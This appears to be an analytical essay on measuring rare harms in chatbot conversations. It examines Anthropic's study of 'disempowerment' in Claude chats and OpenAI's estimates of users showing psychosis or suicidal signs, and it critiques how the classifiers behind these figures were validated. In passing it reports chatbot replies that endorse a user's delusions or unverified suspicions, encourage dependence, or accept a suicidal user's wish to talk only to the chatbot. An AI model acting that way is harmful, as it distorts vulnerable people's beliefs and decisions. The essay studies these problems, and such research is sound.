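Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used both methods to look for "disempowerment" in conversations with Claude. They defined three ways a chat could be disempowering: it could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions. They also labelled four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, which were treating the AI as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable, such as during a crisis.

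The codebook has four levels for each of the seven categories: none, mild, moderate and severe. Reality distortion is severe if, for example, the AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. The researchers mainly counted the *potential* for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

Researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and kept 110,233 (7.35%). Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these in every category.

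Opus labelled 0.076% of the full sample, or about 1,140 conversations, as having severe potential for reality distortion. The other two kinds of severe disempowerment potential were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality-distortion potential.

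The sample is so large that chance variation is small. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.076% figure runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. But this interval doesn't account for rating errors, which matter far more than chance variation.

### What "within one level" can show

The paper reports that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one severity level of a human rating. The test, described in Appendix B, used 50 English-language conversations on which users had sent feedback. The researchers chose them using an earlier classifier's ratings and included extra conversations that it had rated severe. One person rated each conversation in all seven categories, which gave 350 ratings.

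Opus gave the same rating as this person 260 times (74.3%) and was within one level 337 times (96.3%). The other 13 ratings were off by more than one level. Exact agreement was highest for authority, dependence and attachment, and lower for handing over decisions. The appendix gives no precision or recall for the "severe" level. Because there was only one human labeller, we can't know how often a second person would have agreed.

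Agreement within one level is a weak test for a rare top category. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every correct rating except "severe". If 0.076% of ordinary chats are truly severe, this program would score more than 99.9% on them without finding any of the severe ones.

The measure also counts any confusion between "moderate" and "severe" as within one level, although the 0.076% depends on where the line between them falls. The study's analysis of reality distortion drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, of which at least 6,000 were rated moderate. If Opus rated one in ten of 6,000 truly moderate conversations severe, it would add 600 false severe cases, more than half the reported number. Rating severe conversations as moderate would make the reported share too low.

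A false-alarm rate of just 1% would account for nearly all the severe ratings, because Opus would wrongly rate about 1,100 of the 110,233 screened conversations severe. A rate of 0.5% would account for about half.

A test with 50 conversations can't rule this out. Even if none of the 50 was truly severe and Opus raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%. To show that false alarms made up no more than about a tenth of the count, the researchers would need Opus to raise none on roughly 3,800 screened conversations that weren't severe. But the 50 conversations were unusually difficult, so Opus probably makes fewer mistakes on ordinary chats, though the published figures don't show how many fewer.

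Reading a random 200 of the 1,140 conversations that Opus rated severe would take much less work and would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) took this approach with a different rare label, for online research tasks that explicitly banned the use of AI. The study's random validation sample contained too few bans to test the label, so the researchers read all 73 AI-assisted submissions that the model had flagged. They confirmed 61, a precision of 83.6%, but couldn't estimate how many the model had missed.

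Anthropic's privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the December conversations, but they could read flagged conversations from users who had sent feedback, and so roughly estimate precision.

Even a person who reads the chat may not know the right label. In one of the codebook's examples of severe distortion, a user believes their husband is poisoning them, and the AI treats the suspicion as well founded. This counts as distortion because the AI encourages a claim nobody has verified, but some people who say such things are in danger. Role-play doesn't count as distortion if the user knows it is fiction, and a transcript doesn't always show whether they do.

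Opus may also miss cases because, unlike a human labeller, it is a Claude model rating replies written by Claude models, 12.6% of them by Opus 4.5 itself. If the model that wrote a reply accepted a false belief as plausible, Opus might accept it too.

### The screen and the signs of actual harm

Sharma and colleagues tested the screening model on 5,000 other conversations with user feedback. It kept about 88% of those that Opus had rated moderate or severe in any category. No person labelled the conversations, so the 88% measures agreement between two models. The screen kept 21.6% of all 5,000, three times the share it kept from the December sample, so the feedback conversations were clearly not typical.

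The screen's misses probably matter less than its false alarms. If it also missed 12% of the severe cases in December, correcting for those misses would raise the 0.076% figure only to about 0.086%.

The evidence is thinnest for harm that had apparently already happened. Opus flagged 0.048% of conversations for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and 0.018% for signs that a user had taken an action they regretted. To validate these labels, the researchers revised the prompts until the results matched their own judgement on "a handful of positive examples". They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations in the larger collection where they found those examples.

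That argument shows only that the false-alarm rate is low. If Opus flags 0.048% of conversations, its false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.048%, but a rate that low could still account for every flag. The researchers also expect to have missed cases, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. They call their estimates a likely lower bound, but that is true only if the missed cases outnumber the false alarms.

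Comparisons between topics are probably more reliable than the overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. If emotional language triggers false alarms, they could exaggerate this gap, but it would take many to create all of it. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations with user feedback. They leave the cause open because the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed.

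### Anthropic's earlier check on emotional conversations

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) compares Claude's labels with those of three human raters. The raters labelled 11 conversations, discussed their disagreements and then worked independently until they had labelled 100 in total. All the conversations came from users who had agreed to share them. Claude's labels agreed with the raters' 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation, such as coaching or companionship, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back, and 93.9% on whether the user only wanted content written.

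Anthropic had set a target of more than 80% agreement. This may be enough to describe common kinds of conversation, but a model could reach that average while mislabelling every conversation of a rare kind. The appendix includes prompts for labelling users' concerns, but the validation didn't cover them.

The study's sentiment label can't replace a concern label either. Claude was prompted to rate the feeling expressed and ignore the subject, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" counts as positive.

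### How OpenAI checked its usage labels

Chatterji and colleagues prompted a language model to label ChatGPT messages by topic, by whether they were for work, and by whether the user was asking for information, having a task done ("doing") or just expressing something. No person saw the messages. The researchers tested the prompts on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

A commentary on the paper, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that the test in the paper's Appendix B used 149 conversations, and that kappa between the human labellers was 0.46 for topic but only 0.13 for interaction quality. With agreement that low and so few conversations, the test can show little about the quality labels or any rare class.

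Judging whether a chatbot helped somebody seems to be hard for both people and models. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers judged whether users in 300 WildChat conversations had completed their task. They agreed with each other 62% of the time (kappa 0.25). One agreed with GPT-4o-mini 52% of the time, and the other 39%. They concluded that the model was mostly detecting whether the user had a concrete task at all, as opposed to just typing "Hi".

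The "expressing" category matters most for concerns because it includes people who describe a feeling without asking for anything. OpenAI's prompt defines it only as neither asking for information nor requesting a task. A separate study with nearly the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), applied the same three categories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and checked 194 conversations by hand. F1 was 0.84 for "asking" and 0.77 for "doing". For "expressing", recall was 0.78 but precision was only 0.35, so the model put more than twice as many conversations in that category as people did. Many of the extra conversations combined a request with personal details.

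This problem would have gone unnoticed without the new hand labels. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reused OpenAI's classifier prompts without its own manual check, citing earlier validation. However, error rates can change from one collection of chats to the next.

### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress. The figures, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), cover three concerns:

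| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% about 1.2 million. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added up. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

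OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop. In a footnote, it explains that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where false positives can outnumber real cases even with a very accurate test. OpenAI reports the same rate, one in 10,000, for messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

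The post gives no precision or recall, and it doesn't report how many flagged messages a person has read. The published shares are weak evidence that the flags aren't mostly random mistakes. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in mid-2025. If 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users had signs of psychosis or mania, those users sent an average of about four such messages each per week, although rounding allows anything from about two to six. If the flags were mostly random mistakes, most flagged users would have only one. But someone writing a novel about a delusional character could also set off several false alarms.

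OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses to people in serious situations agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. The post doesn't report how often clinicians would agree on which users were possibly psychotic or manic, which is the agreement relevant to the 0.07% figure.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users whose own messages suggested a mental-health emergency at some point in a week, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the AI's replies could seriously distort someone's beliefs. For example, only OpenAI would count a person with psychosis whom the chatbot answers well, and only Anthropic would count a conversation in which the chatbot convinces a healthy person of a conspiracy theory.

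Newer usage reports don't show how common these concerns are. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) used ChatGPT messages to study how people take on tasks from other occupations. Google's ATLAS report on Gemini also measured use across occupations, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. OpenAI has warned that its future mental-health measurements may not be comparable with past ones, so a rise or fall in any updated estimates may be hard to interpret.

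### What outsiders can check

Sharma and colleagues published their full prompts, which show how they distinguish "moderate" from "severe". OpenAI has published its prompts for the work, topic and request-type labels, but the October post only outlines its mental-health categories.

Outsiders can also download some results from Signals, a public OpenAI dataset based on 100,000 messages from adults in each month from July 2024 to December 2025. It gives shares broken down by broad topic and age group, among other things, with random noise added to protect individual messages. It has no category for mental health. A message about suicide could fall under "self-expression", along with small talk and games, or under "practical guidance", which includes health advice. The sample would also be too small to count rare concerns. At OpenAI's estimated rate, only about ten of each month's 100,000 messages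 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

People outside the companies can't read the conversations behind the published percentages, so they can't measure the precision of the flags, look for missed cases or find out whether two clinicians would agree about them. They can calculate how few errors would distort a percentage, but not how many errors there were.

Researchers can also send messages to chatbots and label the replies. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how chatbots respond when someone with suicidal thoughts turns down a suggestion to get help. A model labelled the replies, and a person checked a sample of 111 that included extra examples of rare behaviour. The researchers analysed only labels with a kappa above 0.60, which excluded the label for whether the chatbot accepted the user's wish to talk only to it (0.28). They also warned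 that agreement on a sample like this doesn't show how common each behaviour is. Such tests can show how a chatbot treats people in crisis, but not how many of them use it.

The most useful check for outsiders may be to run Anthropic's published prompts on the largest version of WildChat, which has about 4.8 million conversations. If severe reality-distortion potential were as common there as in the December sample, the model would flag about 3,600 conversations, and people could read a few hundred of them. This would show how often people agree when the model rates a conversation "severe". It wouldn't confirm or refute the 0.076% rate, because WildChat covers other chatbots, with different users from Claude's.
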